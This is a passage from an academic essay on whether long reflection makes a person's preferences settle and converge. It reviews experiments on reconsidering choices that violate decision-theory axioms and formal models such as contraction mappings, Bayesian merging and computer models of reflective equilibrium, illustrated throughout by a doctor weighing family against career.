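Across all 468 conflicts, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. In the few remaining cases they did something else, such as changing a choice without removing the conflict. Subjects who had accepted a rule opposite to an axiom were more likely to drop the rule (35%) than to change their choices to fit it (20%). Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes by people's own standards.

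The figure for transitivity is less encouraging than it looks. In the appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck show that 32 of the 41 conflicts came from a list in which subjects compared one lottery with sums of money from $14 to $16.50. A subject violated transitivity if, say, she preferred the lottery to $15 but preferred $14.50 to the lottery. She had probably made a mistake, or did not much care which she got. The other nine conflicts were cycles among three different lotteries, like the doctor's cycle of jobs. Subjects changed their choices in five of these, dropped transitivity in two and left the conflict unresolved in two. Nine cases are too few to show how people treat a cycle they have reasons for.

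Nielsen and Rehbeck also asked their subjects to rank the chance to reconsider against a payment of $1. Fewer than half would give up the dollar. The expected values of the lotteries differed by a little less than $1.75 on average, so a dollar was a fairly high price. Still, the argument for long reflection assumes that unresolved conflicts leave people worse off by their own standards, and many of these subjects did not think resolving theirs was worth a dollar.

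A further experiment, with 500 people online, tested only independence. When subjects' choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. The results for the opposite rule were almost the same, at 31% and 22%. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online subjects pay less attention and understand less, which would make their answers more random.

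These subjects also took a cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Subjects who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom as to drop it (36% against 17%). Subjects who scored above average did each about equally often (27% against 30%). People who dropped the axiom also took longer before their first click (41 seconds against 28). These are only correlations, and 41 seconds is not long reflection, but both results are the opposite of what we would expect if more reflective people sided with independence.

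### Experiments that found the opposite

Other economists have challenged Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) contrast their method with that of Humphrey and Kruse (2024, 2025), who returned to Slovic and Tversky's approach.

In their 2024 experiment, Humphrey and Kruse gave 147 people in Germany an Allais problem with real money at stake, then had each person read an argument against the choices they had made. Initially, 60 people violated independence, and 32 of them changed their choices to obey it after reading. But of the 87 people who had obeyed independence, 33 stopped doing so after reading Allais's argument, and 31 of those switched to exactly the pair of choices he defended. The number of people violating independence therefore went from 60 to 61.

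According to Herweg and colleagues, participants in the 2025 experiment often kept choices that violated an axiom. This confirms Slovic and Tversky's result with five times as many people. The argument for independence persuaded 53% of its readers, while Allais's argument persuaded 36%. But each person read only one argument, so we don't know whether those who changed their minds would have changed them back after reading the other.

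Herweg and colleagues kept most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure but changed the parts they thought favored the axioms. They ran their main experiment with 237 people in Bonn (the match with the number of returning Cornell students is a coincidence). They left out the opposite rules, since almost any sensible rule looks good beside an absurd one. They let people reconsider all their choices about an axiom together, whether or not there was a conflict. They also displayed the lotteries in a way that could make a violation look reasonable, as in this example:

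| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery 1 is better by the dominance axiom. Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38%. However, someone who takes Lottery 1 may get nothing when Lottery 2 would have paid €30. If she hates that kind of regret, she may prefer Lottery 2.

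Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and changing her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes, roughly the reverse of Nielsen and Rehbeck's result.

Much of the difference depends on whom the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had accepted the axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points:

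| Axiom | Accepted it at the start | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, only those who accepted it at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck's method leaves out people who never wanted an axiom, violated it and stood by their choices. Herweg and colleagues have good reason to include everyone, because these people are the clearest examples of those who reject an axiom. But they may also have misunderstood the axiom, or not cared enough to change anything. Subjects had to press a button before they could make changes, and in about 90% of cases they did not change their view of the axiom. Herweg and colleagues doubt that fatigue explains their result, because people changed their view of the axiom in 29% of the intentional violations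 but only 3% of the mistakes.

The main result is also based on a minority of the subjects. Only 55 of the 237 people consistently treated their violations as intentional, while 26 consistently treated them as mistakes and another 26 never violated an axiom. The rest, more than half of the subjects, responded differently to different axioms or ended up with views and choices that were hard to interpret.

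How the experimenters displayed the lotteries strongly affected whether people violated dominance. In the main experiment, 52% of people violated it at least once. When Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries as a simple list of prizes and their overall probabilities, nobody did. Results for the other three axioms were much the same as before, and between 71% and 87% of the classified violations were intentional. So people's support for dominance may depend on whether the regret is visible when they choose, but the display does not explain why they rejected the other axioms.

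### Pressure, one-sided explanations and the wish to seem consistent

Subjects sometimes work out what a researcher seems to want and do it, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. In these experiments, a researcher who points out a conflict between choices may seem to want people to remove it. Benjamin and colleagues admit that they could have been more careful about this. Their program told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different one in another, which hinted at an error. They also used the same letters for the same options in different formats, so students could guess which answers were supposed to match.

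When Benjamin and colleagues asked students about their consistent answers, the students changed them only 1.9% of the time, so merely being asked doesn't explain the changes to inconsistent answers. But the program pointed out no conflict in these cases, so the check doesn't measure how much of the 46.0% came from pressure to remove one. The researchers suggest also asking people whether they want to change a reconsidered choice back to the original, which would push them the other way.

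Students said they had tried to please the researchers for only about 1% of the answers they changed and 3% of those they refused to change. This is somewhat reassuring, although people may not notice or admit such a motive. Paying subjects according to their choices is a better safeguard, because those who change a choice just to please someone may lose money. Nielsen and Rehbeck could pay people according to their reconsidered choices, but the Cornell students got the same fee whatever they did.

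A one-sided explanation could produce similar results even if participants had no wish to please. Benjamin and colleagues argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's coloured circles make an axiom look simple and attractive, and leave out reasons someone might break it, such as regret. The opposite rules don't correct for this, because nobody has a good reason to follow them.

People have supported the independence axiom less when researchers explained the arguments on both sides. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Vincent Eli, who taught people three rules: the independence axiom, one based on Allais's reasoning, and one that conflicts with both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais recommends. However, people can also feel pressured by an argument against an axiom, and nobody knows how to equalize the pressure from the two sides.

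Tosun and Navarro-Martinez, in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, tried to separate some of these effects. They ran two experiments with 450 people each, one on the prisoner's dilemma and one on a game in which players contribute money to a common fund. In both games, a player earns most by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if none do. One group could choose between a selfish rule and a cooperative one, a second saw only the selfish rule, and a third received no explanation of their inconsistencies.

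Tosun and Navarro-Martinez conclude that most departures from the selfish rule reflected preferences, not mistakes. But we can learn little about the axioms from this, because a player who cares about the others, or about fairness, can cooperate and still maximise expected utility.

People may also remove conflicts because they want to seem consistent, either to themselves or to others. The argument about long reflection relies on motives like the doctor's own wish for her choices to fit together. If she only wants to impress a researcher, she will probably lose interest in consistency once she gets home.

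Benjamin and colleagues compared students' choices at the two visits for signs that they just wanted tidy answers. A student with that aim could have made her answers consistent in one way at the first visit and in another way at the second. After reconsideration, the share of choices that matched across the two visits rose slightly, from 68.1% to 72.2%. This suggests that students were moving towards something stable, but it does not prove that they cared about the axioms. A student who usually prefers the safe plan but sometimes picks the risky one carelessly might resolve each conflict in favor of her usual answer. Her choices at the two visits would then match more often, even if she only wanted to look tidy.

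Experimenters can best avoid pressuring people by not mentioning any conflict. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman (2021), who gave people 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of them. The average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on an index where 1 means complete consistency with expected utility theory. People therefore move somewhat towards the axioms when nobody has told them that they violated one. They closed only about a quarter of the gap, but they could not revise every choice.

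### From two hours to a long life

The longest of these experiments took each student about two hours over two visits. It can show how people begin to revise their choices, but later revisions could go in many directions. Benjamin and colleagues found that inconsistencies were still falling after eight rounds, and say they do not know whether more rounds would eliminate them or whether some would remain permanently.

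Students also lost some of their progress in less than a month. They started the second visit with fewer inconsistencies than at the start of the first, but more than at the end of it. Most of them faced new amounts of money on the second visit, so they must have learned something more general than a set of answers.

The same comparison gives a hint about path independence, because the program put the questions in a new random order at the second visit. Among students who happened to get the same amounts of money both times, 77.7% of reconsidered choices matched across the two visits, compared with 72.5% of the original ones. More than a fifth of the reconsidered choices therefore still differed. Some of these differences may come from near ties or carelessness rather than the order of the questions. The students also remembered doing the exercise before, so they did not start the second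 visit fresh.

More rounds might not help an actual person. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, too much to be due to chance. Idealised reflection would remove this fatigue, but experimenters cannot, so these data don't show what a tireless person would do.

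The experiments also leave out two of the hardest parts of the doctor's task. A computer found the subjects' conflicting choices for them, but the doctor has to notice her own, perhaps years after making them. The lottery experiments asked people only to weigh money against risk, so someone could resolve every conflict of that kind and still not know how much salary to give up for an hour with her children.

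## What a proof of convergence would need

No experiment can follow a person through fifty years of reflection, so anyone who wants to show that long reflection makes choices converge has to argue from how reflection works. The strongest such argument would be a mathematical proof, which would require writing the reflection process as a rule.

Let s₀ be the doctor's judgments, principles and preferences when she starts to reflect, and let e₁, e₂ and so on be what she meets along the way, such as arguments, facts and experiences. A rule of revision, F, takes her present state and the next thing she meets, and gives her next state:

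sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, eₜ₊₁)

We can now state the three claims precisely:

- Settling: there is a fixed point s*, meaning that F(s*, e) = s* for everything she might still meet, and her states either reach s* or get as close to it as we like.
- Coherence: her preferences in s* satisfy the axioms.
- Path independence: starting from s₀, she ends at the same s* whatever order she meets things in.

Agreement would mean that people with different starting states also end at the same s*.

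A proof of convergence needs a measure of the distance between states. This is easy if a state is a single number, but nobody has an accepted measure of how far a devout outlook is from a hedonistic one. Showing that the states settle is also not enough. A doctor who never changes her mind about anything settles immediately, so the proof has to use a rule for changing states that we would be willing to call reflection.

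### Three rules for one weight

Suppose that the doctor's state is a single number w between 0 and 1, the weight she gives to her family. She gives the remaining 1 − w to status. She learns nothing new and simply reconsiders, so her next weight, w′, depends only on w. She might follow any of these rules:

- Halfway rule, w′ = 0.5w + 0.3: she moves halfway from her present weight to 0.6.
- Reversal rule, w′ = 1 − w: she decides that she has neglected one motive, and swaps the two weights.
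- Snowball rule, w′ = w²/(w² + (1 − w)²): the stronger motive directs her attention to points in its favor, and so grows stronger.

| Rule | Start | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Reversal | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Snowball | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Snowball | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

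Under the halfway rule, every starting weight leads to 0.6. Under the reversal rule, the doctor alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever, although she could rank her jobs consistently at any given moment. (She would stay put only if she started at exactly 0.5.)

Under the snowball rule she settles, but the order of two small experiences can determine where. Suppose she starts at 0.5. An afternoon with her children would raise her weight by 0.01, and news of a colleague's prize would lower it by 0.01. If the afternoon comes first, she goes to 0.51, reconsiders and reaches 0.52. The news then takes her back only to 0.51, and she ends up caring only about family. If the news comes first, she ends up caring only about status.

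The idea of reflection doesn't determine which rule she will follow. Moderating her view, listening to the side she has neglected, and following the reasons that seem stronger all sound sensible. Watching her for a short time wouldn't help much either. If she starts at 0.51, three steps take her to about 0.59 under the halfway rule and 0.58 under the snowball rule, but over time she approaches 0.6 under the halfway rule and 1 under the snowball rule.

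### Rules that bring outlooks closer together

The halfway rule works because it is a contraction, a rule that brings any two states closer together. Doctors who start at 0.2 and 1 are 0.8 apart, then 0.4, then 0.2. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and leads to it from every start. He assumed that the space of states has no gaps, and that for some number c below 1,

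d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y)

for all states x and y, where d is the distance between them. For the halfway rule, c is 0.5. The reversal rule leaves distances unchanged, and the snowball rule can increase them, since it moves 0.49 and 0.51 from 0.02 apart to 0.04 apart.

If reflection were a contraction on all possible outlooks, everyone who reflected by the same rule would come to agree, including Street's perfectly coherent Caligula. So a defender who follows Rawls in giving up agreement can't assume this. She could make the weaker assumption that reflection brings outlooks near the doctor's closer together and never takes the doctor far from her current outlook. That would give the doctor a single endpoint, but we would need some reason to believe it.

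The theorem also assumes that a single rule is applied repeatedly, but the doctor keeps having new experiences. Suppose that a day with her children moves her weight halfway to 1, and a day at the hospital moves it halfway to 0. Both changes are contractions, but if the days alternate, her weight ends up swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. A second doctor who started with a different weight but had the same days would soon have almost the same weight as her each day, though neither would ever reach a final view.

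### A score that rises with every change

A proof can also rely on a score. Suppose the doctor has only finitely many possible states, and some score rises every time she changes her mind. She can never return to a state she has left, so she must eventually stop changing her mind. The score has to rise each time, because if it could stay the same, she could cycle among states with equal scores. For example, a score that treated the two motives alike would be the same at 0.2 and 0.8, so it would not rule out her alternating between them.

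This method does give a proof for part of the doctor's problem. Suppose she has a definite preference between every two of 20 jobs. The number of circles of three jobs among them is then at most 330. While any circles remain, she can always reduce that number by reversing a single preference. If she makes only reversals of this kind, she will have no circles left after at most 330 reversals, and her ranking will be transitive.

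But her final ranking will depend on which preferences she reverses, as it did with jobs A, B and C, because the count is zero whichever way she breaks the circle. For path independence, she would need a score with a single highest point that she could reach from any starting preferences without getting stuck lower down.

She would also need a score for her whole outlook, not just for her circles. This score might measure how well her principles fit her judgments. Philosophers have tried to make this fit exact in formal models, such as the one in Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

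### Learning from evidence

The most attractive comparison is with learning. Suppose the doctor doesn't know whether she would be content in the village in 80% of weeks or in 50%. She gives the higher figure a probability of 0.1, while her husband gives it 0.9. She takes the job and is content in 32 of the first 40 weeks. This record is about 2,230 times as likely if the higher figure is right, so by Bayes' rule her probability rises to 0.996 and his to 0.99995. The order of the good and bad weeks doesn't affect these probabilities.

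Two theorems make this more general. Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem implies that a person who updates by Bayes' rule can be certain that her probability for a hypothesis will settle. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she thinks she may have tomorrow, because if she expected it to rise, she should raise it now. If it kept falling below 0.4 and climbing back above 0.6, a gambler could repeatedly buy bets on the hypothesis at the low price and sell them at the high one, making unlimited profits from bets that she considers fair, which is impossible. In fact, she should expect no more than two such climbs on average, however long she lives.

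David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who update on the same evidence will eventually make nearly the same forecasts, if neither assigns zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. If the doctor had from the start assigned zero probability to being content in 80% of weeks, no run of good weeks could have changed her mind.

These theorems establish more than settling, but they assume that the person is coherent, meaning that her probabilities obey the rules of probability at every step. Their conclusions also hold only with probability 1 according to her own initial assumptions. If those assumptions are badly wrong, the outcome she was certain of may not occur.

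### How values differ

Each of these proofs makes assumptions that are reasonable for some problems but doubtful for values. The doctor's record in the village is evidence about a fact, how often she is content there. There may be no similar fact about how much salary an hour with her children is worth. If reflection constructs that exchange rate, a year in the village may change what she wants instead of teaching her what she already wanted, and evidence from different years can't be combined to estimate anything. Saying that she is trying to learn what rate she would accept after complete reflection assumes what the proof was supposed to show, because there is such a rate only if complete reflection leads her to one answer.

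People also acquire new concepts. Suppose the doctor comes to see private medicine as queue-jumping, and fairness to patients starts to matter to her. Her state used to consist of two weights and now has three, so we can't measure how far she has moved until we decide how to compare the old state with the new one. The number of possible states also grows. Even if she has ranked 20 jobs perfectly, her preferences between those jobs and one new job could create up to 100 circles.

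New concepts are a problem for Bayes' rule too, because it can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that a person was never able to formulate. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes Richard Bradley's proposal that in such cases she keep the ratios between her old probabilities. If she gave two hypotheses 0.6 and 0.4, and now gives a new one 0.2, the old ones become 0.48 and 0.32. The proposal doesn't determine how much weight the new idea deserves, and it can't stop her opinions from moving if new ideas keep arriving.

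The rule of revision may also change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people seeking reflective equilibrium revise their beliefs at all levels, and for Goodman these included the rules of inference. Suppose the doctor trusts her strongest feelings, which favor the village. After moving there, she reads philosophy and comes to trust general principles instead, which favor the hospital. Working at the hospital then convinces her to trust her feelings again. Each change is an improvement by the standard she holds when she makes it, but no single score rises with every change, so she can keep switching between the two forever.

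If we count her standards as part of her state, some fixed law F may well govern how the whole state changes. But F would then describe her whole psychology rather than a method she chose for its merits, and nobody has shown that human psychology is a contraction, raises a score or follows Bayes' rule.

### Reasoning that survives enough questions

Even without a general proof, we might learn something from theorems about narrower kinds of reflection. *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* (Koralus and Mascarenhas, 2013) proves one about questions ("erotetic" means "relating to questions"). In this theory, people treat a statement containing "or" as a question and the next statement as the strongest possible answer to it. Suppose someone hears that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the window, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. She then hears that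 Jane is kneeling by the fire. In one experiment, around 80% of people concluded that Jane was looking at the window. This doesn't follow, since Jane could be kneeling with her eyes shut while Mark peers into the garden.

According to Koralus and Mascarenhas, people make this mistake because the second statement matches the alternative about Jane, so they drop the one about Mark. They can avoid it by first asking whether Jane is kneeling. The alternative about Mark then splits in two, one in which Jane is kneeling and one in which she isn't, and the second statement eliminates only the latter. Koralus and Mascarenhas prove that, when reasoning with "and", "or", "not" and "if", someone who asks about every simple proposition in a statement before accepting it will draw only conclusions that are valid in classical logic.

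Each question can double the number of alternatives. With 20 simple propositions, there may be more than a million alternatives, but people can keep only about five to seven in mind.

In chapters of *Reason and Inquiry* (2023) written with Sean Moss, Koralus extended the theory to probability and decisions. Hoek (2023), in *Review of Philipp Koralus’ Reason and Inquiry*, discusses a magazine that offers an online subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and both together for $125. More people choose both when the print-only offer is listed, although hardly anyone would want print alone. On Koralus and Moss's account, people notice that both together is a better deal than print alone, take this as the answer to which deal is best, and forget the online offer. They could correct themselves by asking how the combined offer compares with the online one.

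Koralus says a person is in erotetic equilibrium when considering any further question from an appropriate range would not change her judgment. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) states the main result that, in this equilibrium, the processes the theory describes are guaranteed to produce judgments that are correct by the standards of logic, probability and rational choice theory. Hoek found a small error in the book's theorem about logic, which one extra condition fixes. He also complains that the formulas make many of the book's claims hard to verify, so the extension to decisions warrants some caution.

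If the result holds, a person's judgments are coherent once no further question would change them, but this doesn't show that she will ever reach that state. *Humans in Humans Out* adds that equilibrium is often too demanding to reach. It is also unclear how much the guarantee would help with conflicting values. If the doctor accepts transitivity and holds her three circular preferences, enough questions will show her that she can't keep all four, but logic allows her to give up any one of them.

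*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025), a paper about how AI advisers could help people think for themselves, gives further reasons not to expect convergence. Koralus argues that people should seek equilibrium only weakly, by responding to questions when they arise, because anyone who tried to take on every question would end in scepticism and be unable to decide anything. A person enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether she would enjoy another table more, even if the answer would be yes. Nor can anyone fully settle which questions are appropriate, since they would also have to settle which questions belong in that inquiry. A philosophy tutor and her student may also consider the same questions, answer some differently because their intuitions differ, and both be in equilibrium.

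### Refining one's values

London and Mohseni come closer to the doctor's problem, because their theorem is about a person who learns what she values. They use a version of decision theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which a person assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions, including propositions about what she will do. She can therefore always divide an option into more specific ones. London and Mohseni call this refinement and illustrate it with an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange. Once the two think about why they want it, they realise that the arborist needs the seeds and the baker needs the rind.

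Suppose the doctor gives the village job a utility of 10 and the clinic 9.5. She has never thought about whether she would live in the village or commute from the city, and if she took the job without thinking about it, she would be equally likely to do either. She believes that reflection could go in two ways, each with a probability of one half:

| What she might conclude | Village job, living there | Village job, commuting | Average | Her best option |
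|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village life suits her values | 14 | 10 | 12 | Live in the village, 14 |
| It doesn't | 7 | 9 | 8 | Take the clinic job, 9.5 |

If she reflects before choosing, she can expect her best option to be worth (14 + 9.5)/2 = 11.75, compared with 10 if she takes the village job now. She gains because she can take the job if it turns out to be the better version and drop it otherwise, instead of accepting the average.

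London and Mohseni prove that this holds quite generally. If V₀ is the utility of her best option now, and V₁ is the utility of her best option after refining it, then

E[V₁] > V₀

where E stands for what she expects on average. The proof is short, because the better of two versions is always worth more than their average unless they are equally good. It assumes that:

- Her preferences already satisfy axioms much like those of a rational agent, including completeness and transitivity.
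- The utility she gives an option now equals the utility she expects to give it after refining it. London and Mohseni call this the Refinement Reflection Principle. In the example, (12 + 8)/2 = 10.
- She is uncertain what she will conclude, and gives no probability to finding the versions equally good.
- Reflection costs nothing.

They also show that refinement can resolve a conflict between two values without putting them on a common scale. Suppose the hospital job scores 8 for status and 5 for family, while the village job scores 2 and 7. The doctor looks more closely and finds that the hospital offers a research post that scores 9 and 8, and a ward post that scores 7 and 2. The research post is best for both status and family, so she no longer needs to decide how much status is worth in family time. Doctors sometimes find such posts, but the theorem establishes only that she has some chance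 of finding one, assuming she thought it possible to begin with.

London and Mohseni prove that each further refinement raises the expected value of her best option. This supports the ordinary advice to think before choosing, but it doesn't show that thinking leads to a final answer. If there is a limit to how good any option can be, these expected values must level off, but her choice needn't settle. The village and the clinic might stay almost equal while each new refinement puts the other ahead.

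London and Mohseni do say when she should stop. If successive refinements are worth 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 to her, and each takes time and effort that she values at 0.8, she should make three and then choose. They assume, plausibly but without proof, that the gains shrink towards zero. She stops because more thought isn't worth the effort, although it might still change her mind. In idealised reflection, thinking takes no time or effort, so under this rule she would never stop.

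The theorem also can't show how the doctor becomes coherent, because it assumes that she already is. Her preferences form a circle, so she has no utilities to refine. London and Mohseni's treatment of conflicting values is more flexible because it doesn't require her to weigh status against family, but she must still be able to score each job consistently on each value.

The Refinement Reflection Principle is the assumption most likely to fail in long reflection. It resembles the condition behind Doob's theorem, and if a person's utilities stayed within limits and satisfied the principle at every step, she could expect her valuation of each option to settle. But the principle fits people who are working out more exactly what they already care about. London and Mohseni call this refinement and distinguish it from experiences that transform a person. Over decades the doctor will probably go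 through both, and she may foresee some of the changes. If she expects ten years at the hospital to make her care more about status, and she thinks now that this would be a change for the worse, she has no reason to value the job today as she expects to value it then.

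## What computer models of reflective equilibrium show

To prove that reflection eventually stops changing a person's views, we would need a rule for revising all of those views together and a score that rises with every revision. Beisbart and colleagues supplied both in a model simple enough to run on a computer. The model covers only narrow reflective equilibrium.

### A pool of sentences and a score

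The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic and a fixed list of arguments that link them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts or rejects, and she may have no view on some. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contradict one another in less obvious ways. She also has a theory, which consists of one or more sentences from the pool that serve as her principles. The theory must be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from it, including the principles themselves.

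The main example that Beisbart and colleagues use has seven sentences with no particular meaning. We can let them stand for the doctor's thoughts about how she should work:

| Sentence | Follows from "family first"? | Follows from "career first"? | Her view at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| My family should come first | Yes | No, the opposite | None |
| My career should come first | No, the opposite | Yes | None |
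| I should spend my holidays with my children | Yes | Neither way | Accepts |
| I should refuse weekend work | Yes | No, the opposite | Accepts |
| I should leave my present job | Yes | Yes | Accepts |
| I should do research in the evenings | No, the opposite | Yes | Accepts |
| I should keep up with the journals | Neither way | Yes | Accepts |

Her five commitments are consistent, but neither principle implies them all, and she can't combine the two principles because they conflict. To compare her options, the model gives every pair of theory and commitments a score:

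Z = 0.35·A + 0.55·S + 0.10·F

- A, for account, measures how well the theory matches her commitments. A = 1 − (a/n)², where n is the number of sentences, here seven. To get a, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence in the theory's content on which she has no view.
- S, for systematicity, measures how much the theory covers with few principles. S = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m the number of sentences in the theory's content.
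- F, for faithfulness, measures how much of her starting point she has kept. F = 1 − (f/n)², where f is the number of starting commitments that she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

She alternates between finding the theory that scores highest given her commitments and finding the commitments that score highest given that theory. At each step she keeps her present choice if it is among the best. Otherwise she switches to the best one, picking at random if several tie. She stops when neither kind of revision changes anything.

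In step 1, the doctor can do no better than a theory with two principles, "career first" and "holidays with my children". It contradicts her view on weekend work, which costs 1. It also implies two things on which she has no view, that her career should come first and that her family should not, which cost 0.3 each. So a is 1.6, and the total score is 0.970. "Career first" alone would be simpler, but it would leave out the holidays, so a would be 2.6 and the total only 0.952. Two full rounds then go as follows:

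| Step | What she changes | A | S | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts the theory "career first, and holidays with my children" | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accepts what the theory implies, and so reverses her view on weekend work | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops the principle about holidays | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drops her commitment about holidays | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

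In step 3 she adopts the simpler theory that she passed over in step 1. Because A depends on a square, one commitment outside the theory makes little difference to A once everything else fits. In a third round she finds nothing to improve, so she has reached a fixed point. She puts her career first, accepts weekend work and no longer has a view about her holidays.

But in step 1 another theory, "family first, and keep up with the journals", also scored 0.970, and she chose between the two at random. If she had picked that one, she would have put her family first, given up research in the evenings and stopped having a view about the journals. Her final score would still have been 0.992. So the doctor can start with the same commitments, follow the same rule and settle on either of two opposite principles.

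The result also depends on the weights. Step 4 raised her score by only 0.001. If faithfulness had counted for 0.12 and systematicity for 0.53, she would have kept her commitment about holidays, although her theory didn't imply it. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the right weights are part of the method, vary with the topic or are up to the person. The doctor already lacked a rate of exchange between family time and salary, and to use this model she would also have to decide how much simplicity matters compared with faithfulness to her earlier views.

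### Why the process stops, and where it can get stuck

The doctor can accept, reject or leave open each of seven sentences, so she has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments, and the number of theories is also finite. Her present choice is always one of her options, and she keeps it when it ties for best, so every change she makes raises her score. She therefore can't return to an earlier state, and because there are finitely many states, she must eventually stop.

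Beisbart and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite pool and any weights. The proof helps defenders of reflection, because critics had doubted that anyone could state the method precisely. But it assumes that the pool, arguments, weights and starting commitments stay the same, and those are the things most likely to change when a person reflects for decades.

The fixed point need not be the best state, either. Suppose the doctor starts with only two commitments, to leave her job and to spend her holidays with her children. "Family first" implies both, and if she accepted everything else it implies, she would have a perfect score of 1. But she has to choose a theory before she changes her commitments. At that stage "family first" scores 0.990, because it implies four things on which she has no view. The single principles "holidays with my children" and "leave my present job" each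 score 0.993, because each leaves out only one of her commitments, so she picks one of the two at random. She then drops the commitment it doesn't cover and stops, with that principle as her only commitment and a score of 0.998. To reach the best state, she would have had to change her theory and her commitments together, which the process never allows.

She gets stuck partly because any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, even if nothing else follows from it. In the technical report *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) examine outcomes of this kind, which they call trivial, and discuss other ways to measure systematicity because the original measure has shortcomings.

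Beisbart and colleagues checked how often the process finds a best state. They ran it from 500 random sets of starting commitments, using the seven sentences above, and 95% of runs ended in a best state. About 71% of all runs ended in what they call full equilibrium, a best state in which the person's theory implies all her commitments and nothing else. In another 500 runs, with four sets of starting commitments and random weights, 88% ended in a best state and about 57% in full equilibrium.

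These figures come from one small set of sentences. Freivogel and Cacean tested the original model and three variants with pools of different sizes and a wide range of weights. These settings so strongly affected how often a model reached a best state or full equilibrium, and how well it removed inconsistencies, that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which version performs best, or how well. They advise users to choose a version for the case at hand. The 95% is therefore only weak evidence about the doctor, who has far more than seven thoughts about her work.

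### How often different runs end in the same place

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the same model to ask whether the endpoint is unique. The study generated 13,000 random structures, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments, and two random sets of starting commitments for each structure. It gave account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10, because a search had found that these weights favored full equilibrium. When several options tied, the program followed all of them instead of picking one, so it could find every endpoint open to a person:

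| What Freivogel counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 | 52% |
| Those that led to only one | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs of people with one full equilibrium each who reached the same one | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |

The second row bears on path independence. Of the 26,000 starting points, 40% led to exactly one full equilibrium and nearly half led to none, so most of those that led to any led to only one. In this model, one person can reach different endpoints only through ties, because she considers every sentence and argument at every step. An actual person meets them in some order, which gives her more ways to diverge.

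Larger topics would probably make a unique result less likely. Freivogel mentions a study in which the philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer applied reflective equilibrium to a principle of precaution and needed well over a hundred elements. A pool of a hundred sentences allows 3¹⁰⁰ sets of commitments, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which creates many more chances of a tie. Freivogel concludes that defenders of the method should stop expecting a unique result and accept that several views can be justified.

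People came closer to agreement. Freivogel called two people's commitments compatible if someone could hold them all without contradiction. Among pairs who both reached full equilibrium, 7% had compatible commitments at the start and 31% at the end. However, a pair also counts as incompatible if either person contradicts herself, and many of the random starting sets were inconsistent, so some of the increase must come from people removing their own contradictions rather than moving towards each other. When Freivogel compared commitments sentence by sentence, the typical pair became only slightly more alike. Of the pairs that were compatible at the start, 17% were incompatible by the end.

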